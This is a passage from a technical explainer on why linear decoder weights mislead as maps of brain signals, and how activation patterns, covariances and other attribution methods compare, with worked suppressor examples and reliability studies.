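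When outputs are correlated, each pattern describes what happens as one output changes and the others stay fixed. For example, if the second output were x₁ instead of x₂, the pattern for the brain signal would become (0, −1), although its weights had not changed. With x₁ fixed, the brain signal can rise only if the heartbeat falls, and that fall appears in the second channel. Calculating the covariance of the features with the first output alone would still give (1, 0). For uncorrelated outputs, the two calculations agree up to scale. Haufe and colleagues note that many, but not all, methods produce uncorrelated outputs by default.

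With fewer outputs than features, W has no inverse. Using the pseudoinverse instead, which many software packages provide for non-square matrices, gives the wrong activation patterns. For a single output, the pseudoinverse is the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Weights of 1 and 2 become 0.2 and 0.4, so the feature without the signal still has twice the value of the other. The pseudoinverse ignores the covariances in the data, which are needed to distinguish a weight that amplifies the signal from one that cancels noise.

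### When weights and patterns agree, and how to go back

If the features are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, Σ only rescales the weights, and the pattern of a single output is proportional to them. The weights are then as safe to read as a map as the pattern is. If the features are uncorrelated but have different variances, each weight is multiplied by its feature's variance, so the pattern has the same zeros and signs as the weights but different relative sizes. Weights can also be proportional to their pattern by coincidence, as when two correlated features have equal variances and equal weights. Haufe and colleagues point out that neuroimaging data hardly ever have uncorrelated features, and standardising the features does not remove their correlations.

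Rearranging the formula gives the weights for a known pattern:

W = Σ⁻¹AC.

This is useful when the signal stays the same but the noise changes. In the hand-movement example, the old weights did badly in a new session where the noise correlation had changed sign. The pattern (1, 0) is still correct, and combining it with the new covariance matrix gives weights in the proportion 1 to −2, which raises accuracy from about 81% back to 99%. Computing the covariance matrix doesn't require class labels, so the new recordings would not need to be labeled.

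In *Post-hoc modification of linear models*, Van Vliet and Salmelin (2020) improved a model by editing its activation pattern and converting the result back into weights. They recorded EEG while people read pairs of words, and tried to predict how strongly the two words were associated. Each participant provided only 200 examples, while the model had 1,600 features (32 electrodes at 50 points in time), so the data alone could not determine the weights well. But researchers already knew that the brain responds to word associations about 400 milliseconds after the second word.

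Van Vliet and Salmelin reduced the entries of the pattern outside the period around 400 milliseconds, then calculated new weights. These weights could still be large at other times, so the model could use measurements that help to cancel noise, which would have been lost if the data had been cut down to that period. They also moved each person's pattern towards the average pattern of the other participants, and used the regular structure of the features to better estimate the covariance matrix. Together, the changes raised the correlation between predicted and actual association strength by 0.088 on average across 22 participants, though each change on its own brought only a small improvement. The results fit the idea that patterns transfer between people better than weights do, but the study measured prediction and did not check the patterns against a known source.

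### For least squares, the pattern is the plain covariance

For models fitted by ordinary least squares, the conversion leads to a very simple result. The weights are w = Σ⁻¹t, where t is the list of the features' covariances with the target. Multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse:

a = ΣΣ⁻¹t / Var(ŝ) = t / Var(ŝ).

With least squares, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, which you can calculate one feature at a time without fitting a model. Least squares leaves errors that have no covariance with any feature. The output equals the target minus these errors, so each feature has the same covariance with the output as with the target.

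In the earlier table, the two standardised features always had correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with the target. The second feature's weight ranged from 0.64 to −1.26 as the correlation between the features varied, but the two values in the activation pattern are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3 in every row.

The same result applies to linear discriminant analysis, which is a special case of least squares. Its pattern is proportional to the difference in means, the average feature vector of one class minus that of the other. For the hand-movement classifier this difference is (3, 0), which is proportional to the pattern (1, 0). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) concludes that for this classifier, without any penalty on the weights, the pattern completely removes the influence of suppressors. In a finite sample, a suppressor would still get a small value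 by chance.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a least-squares model predicts the target better than any single feature can, but that its pattern adds no information beyond each feature's covariance with the target. A researcher who has the target values and only wants to know which features covary with them could skip the model.

### What the conversion adds

The pattern differs from the plain covariance when the model is not fitted by unpenalised least squares, because the pattern describes the model's output and the covariance describes the target. In ridge regression on the hand-movement data, the weights shrink as the penalty on large weights increases, and their ratio approaches 1 to 0, so the classifier ends up relying on x₁ alone. Its output is then a multiple of x₁, which has variance 3.27 and covariance −0.30 with x₂. The pattern becomes (1, −0.09), although x₂ has no covariance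 with the target. The pattern still correctly describes the output, which now contains noise that x₂ shares.

For this reason, Haufe and colleagues recommend checking how accurately the model predicts new data before interpreting its pattern, and the decoding tutorial also advises caution when accuracy is low. But with few examples, a penalty often brings the output closer to the true signal, which improves the pattern too.

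*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (Mauri, Cerri and colleagues, 2023) derives the conversion from the standard regression of each voxel of a brain scan on a known variable, such as the person's age. Replacing the true ages with the model's predictions gives the formula of Haufe and colleagues. The weights affect the resulting pattern only through the predictions, so two models with similar predictions get similar patterns, even if one of them gives zero weight to a whole hemisphere of the brain.

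In *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues (2021) describe a system that turned one participant's brain activity into sound, though not yet into intelligible speech. The system used 40 linear classifiers, one per frequency band, each of which chose among nine levels of loudness. The researchers converted the weights into activation patterns and averaged their absolute values to get one number for each electrode and time delay. The values were high in parts of the frontal cortex, which supports the conclusion that frontal activity covaries with the models' outputs. Angrick and colleagues drew a slightly different conclusion, that the models rely mainly on frontal activity. However, a feature can have a high value in a pattern even when its weight is zero, as x₂ did when the noise correlation was 0.5.

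The conversion is also useful when nobody knows the signals' true values. If a method separates a recording into components without labels, we have no target for calculating a covariance, but we can still calculate the covariances between the components and the features.

### A simulation with 64 features

To test the conversion against a known answer, Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal, which was the class label (1 or −1) plus random noise, appeared in two patches with opposite signs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the signal also appeared in the upper left corner, and in the upper right, where there was no signal. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% further noise. The correlations between channels in this further noise changed from one dataset to the next.

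They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. On each dataset, they trained three versions of logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities: one without a penalty, one with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and one with a penalty on their squares. They measured how well each map correlated with the true pattern of the signal across the 64 channels.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
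|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squares | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96–0.99 |
| Activation patterns of all three classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |

The penalties made the weights look more like the true pattern, but all three classifiers still had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The converted patterns were close to the true pattern and to each other, although the weights they came from looked very different. The patterns also varied much less between datasets than the weights did, because the weights change with the noise in each dataset while the pattern of the signal stays the same. Haufe and colleagues report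 the same contrast in practice, even between datasets from one person in a single session.

The plain covariance and the converted patterns showed no significant difference in performance. The result for least squares predicts this, though it holds only approximately for logistic regression. The plain correlation did worse because it divides the covariance by the channel's standard deviation. The distractor greatly increased that standard deviation in the upper left corner, so the correlation there was low even though the signal was as strong as in the lower left.

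The simulation closely matched the method's assumptions. The data came from a linear forward model, the signal and distractor were uncorrelated, and there were about 16 samples per feature. The simulation shows that under these conditions the conversion works and weights can fail badly. It doesn't show that the conversion locates a signal better than a simple covariance when the class labels are available.

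### Brain recordings without a target

Haufe and colleagues also applied the conversion to a five-minute EEG recording of one person sitting in a parked car with closed eyes. During rest, EEG shows strong rhythms at 8 to 13 cycles per second, called alpha rhythms, which come from several parts of the brain. The researchers used a method that separates the signals of 59 electrodes into components and ranks them by how sharply their activity peaks in this range. There was no target because nobody had measured the true rhythms.

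For each of the five strongest components, Haufe and colleagues searched a model of the head for the single electrical source whose scalp voltages would best match the component's activation pattern, then did the same for its weights. The correlation with the best source's voltages ranged from 0.96 to 0.98 for the activation patterns and from 0.27 to 0.56 for the weights. The researchers stress that searching for a source with the weights is wrong in principle and that they did it only as a demonstration.

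The patterns and the weights also gave different source locations. The patterns placed two sources in central areas, one on each side, and three towards the back of the head, which agrees with earlier research on alpha rhythms in the motor and visual systems. The weights were largest at central electrodes for all five components, including the three from the back of the head, and the sources that best fitted the weights all lay at the very surface of the brain.

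The true sources in this person's brain are unknown, so the exact locations cannot be checked from the recording. But the patterns were calculated without the head model, and nothing in the calculation would force them to resemble the voltages produced by a single source. The close fit is therefore good evidence that the patterns reflect how electrical activity spreads from the brain to the scalp.

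A second dataset combined brain scans of an anaesthetised macaque with recordings from an electrode in its visual cortex. The researchers looked for weights on both kinds of measurement that would make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The scans measure changes in the blood that lag behind electrical activity. Reading the weights would have led to roughly the right conclusion here, because both the weights and the patterns showed a lag of about 5 seconds and a strong link to fast electrical rhythms. But the weights were noisier, and only the patterns clearly showed the dip at about 15 seconds and the smooth spread around the electrode that the researchers expected from earlier studies.

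## Where activation patterns fail and what else can locate a signal

An activation pattern describes how the features vary with a model's output, so it locates a signal well only if the output follows that signal closely. The output of real decoders often doesn't. Brain data usually have far more features than examples, so researchers have to constrain the weights to get useful predictions.

### Sparse weights do not mean a sparse signal

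Statisticians call this restraint regularisation. The usual method adds a penalty on large weights to the quantity that training minimises:

squared error + λ × penalty.

A larger λ means smaller weights. In ridge regression, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any exactly zero. In the lasso, it is the sum of their absolute values, which sets many to exactly zero. If a lasso model uses only 20 of 10,000 voxels, that doesn't necessarily mean the signal is in those 20.

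*The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) explains why this doesn't follow. A different set of features, perhaps with none in common, may predict just as well. If two features are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep one more or less at random, while ridge regression gives them nearly equal weights.

Brain data seem to contain a lot of this redundancy. A study of more than 12,000 people, reported by Neuroscience News in 2026, ranked brain connections by how strongly each was associated with an outcome, divided them into ten groups, and trained a separate model on each. Models trained on the second to ninth groups predicted about as well as the one trained on the top 10%, the connections researchers usually select. So a set of features that predicts well may be only a small part of where the signal is.

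Weights can be sparse when the signal is widespread, and they can be spread across several channels when only one carries the signal. In the earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.5, the weights were 1 and 0 although both features carried the signal. In the heartbeat example, both weights were non-zero although only one channel carried it.

### How a penalty can spoil the pattern

A penalty can also damage the pattern itself, as the hand-movement classifier has already shown for a very large penalty. Smaller penalties do the same to a lesser degree. Ridge regression adds λ to each variance in the covariance matrix before inverting it, which here makes the ratio of the weights

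w₂ / w₁ = 0.30 / (0.15 + λ).

The table shows the weights for three penalties, along with the pattern (up to scale) and the accuracy.

| Penalty λ | Weights | Activation pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2.67, 0) | 99.0% |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | (2.97, −0.15) | 97.7% |
| Very large | close to (1, 0) | close to (3.27, −0.30) | 93.1% |

As the penalty grows, the weights look more like the true location of the signal and the pattern looks less like it. The model's output keeps more of the shared noise, so the pattern's entry for x₂ correctly describes how x₂ relates to that output but not how it relates to the target.

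Reading the weights in the last row as a map of the signal gives the right answer, but only by luck, because the weights were also 1 and 0 in the example where both features carried the signal.

For any number of features, a very large penalty makes the weights proportional to the difference in means. The pattern is then Σ times that difference, so a feature's entry is

aⱼ ∝ Σⱼ₁d₁ + Σⱼ₂d₂ + … ,

where Σⱼₖ is the covariance between features j and k, and dₖ is the difference between the class means of feature k. A voxel with no signal therefore gets an entry if it covaries with voxels that have one. Haufe and colleagues describe this as smoothing the difference in means by the covariance of the data. In a brain scan, where neighbouring voxels covary strongly, it can spread the pattern well beyond the region with the signal.

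A moderate penalty can still improve the pattern when examples are few. The quality of the pattern depends on how well the output follows the signal, and tidy-looking weights are not evidence of that. If the target values are available, using the covariance of each feature with the target itself avoids the false entry. This covariance is 1.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, whatever the penalty.

### Weak decoders, correlated signals and confounders

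Activation patterns mislead most when the decoder has learned nothing. Its weights are then essentially random, but multiplying them by Σ amplifies the directions in which the data vary most. In brain recordings these directions tend to be smooth and widespread, so the resulting pattern can look anatomically plausible. You can detect this only from the decoder's accuracy on new data, not from the map.

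Even a perfect decoder has trouble separating signals that occur together. Suppose participants press a button whenever they see a face. Activity in visual and motor areas then rises at the same times, and the pattern for "face" includes the motor areas. The pattern is correct about association, because motor activity does predict faces in these data. According to Haufe and colleagues, encoding models and tests of single features have the same problem, and no analysis of the data can determine whether two processes are correlated because of how the brain works or because of how the experiment was designed. A better experiment can, for example by asking for button presses on a randomly chosen half of the trials.

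Confounders are similar. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, imagine predicting a test score y from two brain connections:

x₁ = y − motion

x₂ = motion

Here "motion" is the person's head movement in the scanner, which distorts the measurements. Adding the two features gives exactly y, so the weights are 1 and 1. If movement is unrelated to the score, x₂ is a suppressor like the heartbeat channel, and its entry in the pattern is zero. But if people with low scores move more, the entry is negative, even though x₂ contains only movement.

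A common precaution is to predict the target from the confounders and then decode only the part left over. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, did this for age, sex and head motion, estimating the adjustment from the training data alone. This precaution works only for measured confounders, and a linear adjustment removes only their linear effects.

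### Covariance or correlation

An activation pattern consists of covariances, so its entries depend on how much each feature varies. This can make an artefact far too prominent. Suppose one electrode records brain activity with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the model's output, while another records eye movements with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of only 0.05. If the output has a variance of 1, the covariances are 0.8 and 2.5, and the eye electrode dominates the map.

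Haufe and colleagues accept that this is technically correct, but suggest looking at correlations in such cases. Correlations have the opposite weakness, because a strong distractor can hide the signal, as it did in the 64-channel simulation. A covariance estimates how much of the signal a feature contains, in the feature's own units, while a correlation estimates how much of the feature's variation goes along with the signal.

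Using correlations instead of covariances doesn't change which entries are zero, so it can't remove the false entry that a penalty creates. It can make that entry look larger. With a very large penalty in the hand-movement example, x₂'s covariance with the output is only 9% as large as x₁'s, but x₂ varies so little that its correlation with the output is −0.43.

### Signals added to real recordings

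Invented examples show that weights can mislead, but not how often they do. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) investigated this in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* by adding artificial signals to real brain activity. They used a five-minute recording from electrodes inside the skull of an epilepsy patient resting with closed eyes, and kept 38 of the 64 electrodes after quality checks.

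The recording contained no experimental events, so the researchers simulated an experiment by marking random moments as the start of condition A or condition B. This gave 60 usable trials of A and 56 of B. They then added a smooth one-second rise in activity to the A trials at some of the electrodes, varying the number of electrodes from 2 to 38 and the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the fluctuations in the average B trial. They therefore knew exactly which electrodes had the signal, while the noise kept the correlations found in real brain activity.

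They then trained two linear classifiers to distinguish A from B. One was a standard support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The other grouped the features by electrode and favoured solutions that used few electrodes. They measured each electrode's contribution to the support vector machine as the average absolute weight over its 1,001 time points.

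Electrodes without the signal ranked high mainly when the signal was weak. They seldom reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and present at many electrodes. The classifier that favoured few electrodes made fewer such errors. For the support vector machine, the average similarity between the weights and the added signal was 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 for whole electrodes, where 1 means the same shape. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, and they consider Haufe and colleagues' examples to be specific cases with weak signals.

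Signal strength may not be the whole explanation. It does not appear in the formula for the classical suppressor, w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂, so a stronger signal would not make the suppressor's weight relatively smaller. That formula assumes enough data to learn the noise correlations, but here there were only 116 trials for 38,038 features. With so little data, a support vector machine probably relies more on the plain difference between the classes, which stands out more as the signal gets stronger. If so, weights might become more misleading with more data, because the classifier would get better at cancelling noise.

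The study also tested each electrode separately for a difference between A and B. In 60% of the settings, these tests found every electrode with the signal, but once the signal strength exceeded 4, they also flagged electrodes without it. The researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among all positives. Its threshold loosens as the number of clear positives rises, so chance differences can pass it. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda point out that other studies often treat such tests as the ground truth.

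These results come from one patient, and the researchers did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which create suppressors. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell which of their settings a real dataset resembles. The study is good evidence that large weights on signal-free features are not inevitable, but someone with a new dataset still can't tell from the weights whether any of the large ones fall on such features.

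### Do weights and patterns repeat in new samples?

With purely real data, nobody knows the true location of the signal. Researchers can still check whether a map looks the same when they compute it from different people's data.

Tian and Zalesky did this with brain scans of 958 young adults. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, and trained a model on each half. The features were 70,500 connections between brain regions. They measured reliability as the intraclass correlation between the two models' weights, which in this study amounts to an ordinary correlation. The table shows the results for ridge regression, with the standard deviation over 100 splits after the ± sign. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

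| Target | Accuracy | Reliability of weights | Reliability of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.19 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.25 |
| Crystallised intelligence | 0.32 | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.18 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.19 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.53 ± 0.32 |

The lasso's weights were even less reliable, at 0.01 to 0.04 for the three cognitive targets. Refitting the ridge and lasso models on the same people gave almost identical weights, so the instability came from the choice of people rather than the fitting procedure.

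The patterns were more reliable on average but varied much more between splits. For fluid intelligence, the standard deviation of 0.25 is larger than the mean of 0.18, so in many splits the two patterns had little in common or even disagreed. Correlations between unrelated lists of about 17 independent numbers would have roughly this spread. A plausible explanation is that a few broad directions of variation dominate the patterns, despite their 70,500 entries. How closely two patterns agree would then depend on whether the models picked up the same directions.

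Many studies estimate reliability by comparing the weights from different rounds of cross-validation, in which the model trains on most of the data and predicts the rest. This hides the problem because, with ten rounds, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their people. Tian and Zalesky found that the overlap inflates the estimates, and they recommend comparing separate groups of people instead.

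Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 5,260 children and 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. They found the following averages for the cognitive measures, with about 2,630 children in each half.

| Method | Accuracy | Reliability of weights | Reliability of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
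| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Kernel ridge regression predicts a child's score from the scores of children with similar brain connections. The researchers converted it into an equivalent linear model, whose patterns were more reliable with 200 children than its weights were with 2,630. Tests of one connection at a time had a reliability of 0.58, between that of the patterns and that of the weights. The kernel method's patterns were less reliable for personality (0.57) and mental health (0.53).

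The penalty in all three models in the table can explain why the patterns did better than the separate tests. Without a penalty, the pattern of a least-squares model is just each feature's covariance with the target, which gives it no obvious advantage over those tests. A penalty smooths the pattern using the covariances between features. These are similar in both halves of the sample, so smoothing makes the two patterns more alike, whether or not the smoothed entries belong to the signal. The false entry in the ridge example would also repeat almost perfectly in a second large sample.

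Chen and colleagues make the general point with a formula. If we compare an estimated map with the true one over many samples, then

average squared error = squared bias + variance.

High reliability means low variance, but the bias can still be large. They therefore describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct map.

Across the 36 measures, those that kernel ridge regression predicted more accurately also had more reliable patterns, with a correlation of 0.78. But when different methods were compared on the same kind of measure, accuracy and reliability showed no clear relationship. Ridge regression was the most accurate method in the table, but its patterns were less reliable than those of the least accurate method.

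*Multilayer meta-matching* (2024) compares patterns from models adapted to only 100 people with a reference pattern from a model trained on the full dataset. Among the methods that reuse models from other datasets, the more accurate ones tended to agree better with the reference. Ordinary kernel ridge regression agreed with it as well as the best of these methods, but the comparison may have favoured kernel ridge regression because the reference was also produced that way.

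The choice of map can change a study's conclusions. Li, Segel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, predicted the ages of 965 adults from 55,278 brain connections, then looked for the brain networks where the important connections were concentrated. Activation patterns and each connection's correlation with age pointed to similar networks, but the raw weights pointed to different ones. Activation patterns and correlations are expected to be similar in theory, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

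### How researchers compute patterns now

The conversion, often called the Haufe transformation, is now routine in brain imaging, but researchers compute it in several ways. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 28 people who were choosing between familiar and new pictures to win rewards, and estimated activity across the cortex from the recordings. They trained a ridge-penalized logistic regression at each time point to detect whether the person was exploring a new option or exploiting a known one, then converted its weights into a pattern.

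Their formula divides Σw by the variance of the actual target, where the original formula divides by the variance of the model's output. Instructions from the neuroimaging laboratory PennLINC also scale by the actual variable. With one output, this choice doesn't affect where the pattern is strongest. But if each moment has its own decoder, the two formulas can give different time courses for the same brain region, because the variance of the output depends on the size of the weights, and therefore on the penalty, while the variance of the target stays the same.

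Replacing the model's output with the target in the covariance is a much bigger change, because it removes the model from the calculation. A researcher can come close to doing this by accident. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) uses the covariance between each brain connection and the model's predictions for the people it was trained on. With more features than people and a weak penalty, a model can reproduce its training targets almost exactly. The pattern is then almost the same as the plain covariance with the target, even if the model predicts badly for new people. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* (2026) instead uses predictions for people the model had not seen, with correlations rather than covariances, and corrects for testing 317 body measures. This better describes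 what the model's predictions reflect in new data.

Yadav and colleagues also discard the signs of the entries, because these can depend on how the classes are labelled, on the penalty, and on correlations between sources. But absolute values do not average out to zero, so a region with only noise still gets a positive average, and a noisier region gets a larger one. The values must therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the same analysis with shuffled labels.

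The researchers interpret their patterns as genuine engagement of the brain regions. A penalised decoder can't guarantee this, as the ridge example shows. But they also fitted a separate model that predicts activity at each point of the cortex from the type of choice. This model doesn't depend on the decoder's weights, so it is a useful check.

### Other ways to locate a signal

Several other methods address the same problem, and the two channels of the heartbeat example show how they differ.

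| Measure | Signal and heartbeat | Heartbeat only |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0 |
| Best accuracy of a threshold on this channel alone | 75% | 50% |
| Structure coefficient | 0.32 | 0 |
| Variance explained only with this channel's help | 100% | 90% |
| Loss of accuracy after shuffling the channel | 50 points | 25 points |
| Feature importance ranking measure | 1 | 0 |

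**Univariate tests** examine each feature's association with the target separately. A positive result supports a conclusion about that feature, and a classical suppressor produces a positive result only by chance. But the tests miss information that exists only in combinations of features, such as when the target depends on whether two features have the same sign. They also have little power when there are many features. In Tian and Zalesky's data, one such procedure found at least one connection significantly associated with fluid intelligence in only 24 of 200 half-samples.

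**Encoding models** predict each feature from the target. With one target and no other variables, the coefficient is the covariance divided by the target's variance, so the map matches the covariance map up to a constant factor. Unlike plain covariance, an encoding model can include other known variables, such as head motion or button presses, and estimate the target's effect with these held constant. If the added variables are strongly correlated with the target, the coefficients become unstable, for the same reason that weights do. An added variable can also act as a suppressor, because it is now an input to the regression.

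A **searchlight analysis** trains a separate decoder on each small region of the brain and maps the accuracies. High accuracy on new data shows that a region contains information about the target, but not which voxel carries it. A region that contains only heartbeat would stay at chance. Unlike a univariate test, a searchlight can combine neighbouring voxels to cancel noise, but it can't use a suppressor outside the region. In the table, a decoder with only the first channel is right 75% of the time, while one with both channels is always right. Haufe and colleagues note that researchers could also compute activation patterns within searchlights, and that averaging these would give a smoothed version of the full pattern.

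**Structure coefficients** are the correlations between each feature and the model's output. Some studies call these correlations activation patterns. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* (2023), for example, correlates each brain measure with the classifier's score. For unpenalised least squares, a structure coefficient equals the feature's correlation with the target divided by the correlation between the model's output and the target. It therefore has the same sign as the feature's univariate correlation with the target, and is zero for the same features. In penalised models, errors in the output carry over to the structure coefficients, as they do to activation patterns.

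The anorexia study adds permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after one feature's values are shuffled. This identifies features that carry information the others don't. But it reflects what the model uses, so a suppressor can score highly. Shuffling the heartbeat channel lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, because the model then subtracts the wrong heartbeat.

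**Commonality analysis** splits the variance that a regression explains into parts unique to each feature and parts that features share. For two features, let R² be the share of variance explained by both, and r₁² and r₂² the shares each explains alone. Then

unique to x₁ = R² − r₂²

unique to x₂ = R² − r₁²

common = r₁² + r₂² − R².

In the heartbeat example, R² is 1, r₁² is 0.1 and r₂² is 0. The unique parts are therefore 1 and 0.9, and the common part is −0.9, which is a sign of suppression. The heartbeat channel's unique part and the common part add up to zero, the share of variance that the channel explains alone. Commonality analysis is therefore very informative for a handful of features. But k features have 2ᵏ − 1 parts, which is 1,023 for ten features and about 18 quintillion for the 64 channels of the earlier simulation.

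**The feature importance ranking measure**, or FIRM, comes from Zien and colleagues and applies to any model that outputs a score. For a feature f, it starts with the average score among all inputs where f has the value t:

q(t) = E[score | f = t].

The importance of f is the standard deviation of q(t) as t varies in the data. If q is constant, knowing the feature's value doesn't change the expected score, and the importance is zero. In the heartbeat example, the score averages 0 whether the second channel is 3 or −3, so that channel's importance is zero. For the first channel, q is 1 when the channel is 4 or −2, and −1 when it is 2 or −4, so its importance is 1.

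For a linear model with Gaussian features, FIRM reduces to

Q = D⁻¹Σw,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the features' standard deviations. These values are proportional to the structure coefficients, and to the activation pattern if the features are standardised. The formula also corrects for the lasso's arbitrary choice between near copies. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99 and the lasso gives them weights of 1 and 0, their importances are 1 and 0.99.

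FIRM can also score features that the model never uses directly. Zien and colleagues generated random DNA sequences and planted the motif GATTACA in half of them, usually with one letter changed. They trained a support vector machine on 5,000 sequences, using short stretches of DNA as features. The motif was rarely intact, so the model relied on shorter fragments, and its weights for the full motif were erratic. FIRM still ranked GATTACA as the most important motif around the positions where they had planted it, because sequences with the full motif also contain all the useful fragments.

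The calculation requires the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown. Zien and colleagues give exact formulas for linear models with Gaussian or binary features, and otherwise suggest estimating q with a straight line. For the first heartbeat channel, a straight line would reduce the importance from 1 to 0.32, because q both rises and falls as the channel's value increases. FIRM also depends on how good the model is. When Zien and colleagues trained a model too simple to learn a logical rule exactly, the importances differed from those they calculated from the true labels. They consider this intended because FIRM is meant to explain the model more than the problem.

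## Why gradients and related attributions have the same problem

A nonlinear classifier has no single list of weights to convert into an activation pattern, so researchers often map its gradient instead. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025), for example, uses networks that estimate cosmological parameters from images, and treats pixels with large gradients as important. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so the misleading weights in the earlier examples are also misleading gradients. Several methods that look different from the gradient have the same problem.

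### How to compute a gradient map

Software computes a gradient by running the input through the network and then working backwards from the output, multiplying together the rates of change of the steps along the way. Take a very small network with the score

2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3 × max(0, x₂ − 5).

Each "max" is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, as many units in deep networks do. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, only the first unit is active. Its output rises by 1 when x₁ rises by 1 and falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1. The score changes by twice as much, so the gradient is (2, −2). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 6, only the second unit is active, and the gradient is (0, 3). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, neither is active, and the gradient is (0, 0).

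In an image classifier, the backward pass calculates the numbers that a saliency map shows. A linear classifier has no units that switch on and off, so its backward pass only multiplies by the weights and returns those same weights for every input.

Some methods modify the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the features. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that common versions of the last two methods amount to computing a gradient with a modified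 rule for the nonlinear units. A linear model has no such units, so all four methods return its weights, in some cases multiplied by the inputs. Haufe and colleagues accordingly list layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

### Thirteen scores for one suppressor

Wilming and colleagues worked out what common attribution methods do with a pure suppressor when the classifier is the best possible one. Their formulas describe the whole population, so no score differs from zero by chance. The problem has two features:

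x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms are Gaussian, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. By the earlier formula for the suppressor's weight, the best classifier chooses the label from the sign of

f = x₁ − r x₂, where r = c s₁/s₂.

With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, r is about 1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of x₁. Using x₂ raises accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%.

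The table shows each method's score for x₂. Scores that depend on the input are for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where the classifier's output is 0.99. The baseline b₂ is zero, and m, the average of x₂ among inputs with the same x₁, is 0.64 here.

| Method | Score of the suppressor x₂ | Value | Always zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −r | −1.01 | No |
| Integrated gradients | −r(x₂ − b₂) | −1.01 | No |
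| LIME | proportional to −r | −1.01 | No |
| SHAP, marginal | −r x₂ | −1.01 | No |
| SHAP, conditional | −r(x₂ − m)/2 | −0.18 | No |
| Partial dependence | −r x₂ | −1.01 | No |
| Permutation importance | 2c²s₁² | 1.02 | No |
| Pixel flipping | c²s₁² | 0.51 | No |
| Nearest counterfactual (change in x₂) | r f/(1 + r²) | 0.49 | No |
| Activation pattern | c s₁s₂ − r s₂² | 0 | Yes |
| Marginal plot | r x₂ − r x₂ | 0 | Yes |
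| FIRM | standard deviation of the marginal plot | 0 | Yes |
| Shapley values of R², full model | weight × covariance with y | 0 | Yes |

Wilming and colleagues scale the weights differently, which changes the sizes of these scores but not which of them are zero. Their printed formulas for integrated gradients and the counterfactual contain slips, so the table uses formulas derived from the definitions.

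Integrated gradients follow a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. A feature's score is the distance it travels multiplied by its average gradient on the way. In a linear model the gradient is wⱼ everywhere on the line, so the score is

wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ).

The features' scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but a suppressor can still have a nonzero score.

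LIME generates random variations of an input, records the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the results. If the original model is linear, LIME recovers its weights up to scale. The variations usually ignore how the features correlate in real data, so LIME's weights can't reveal that x₂ only cancels noise.

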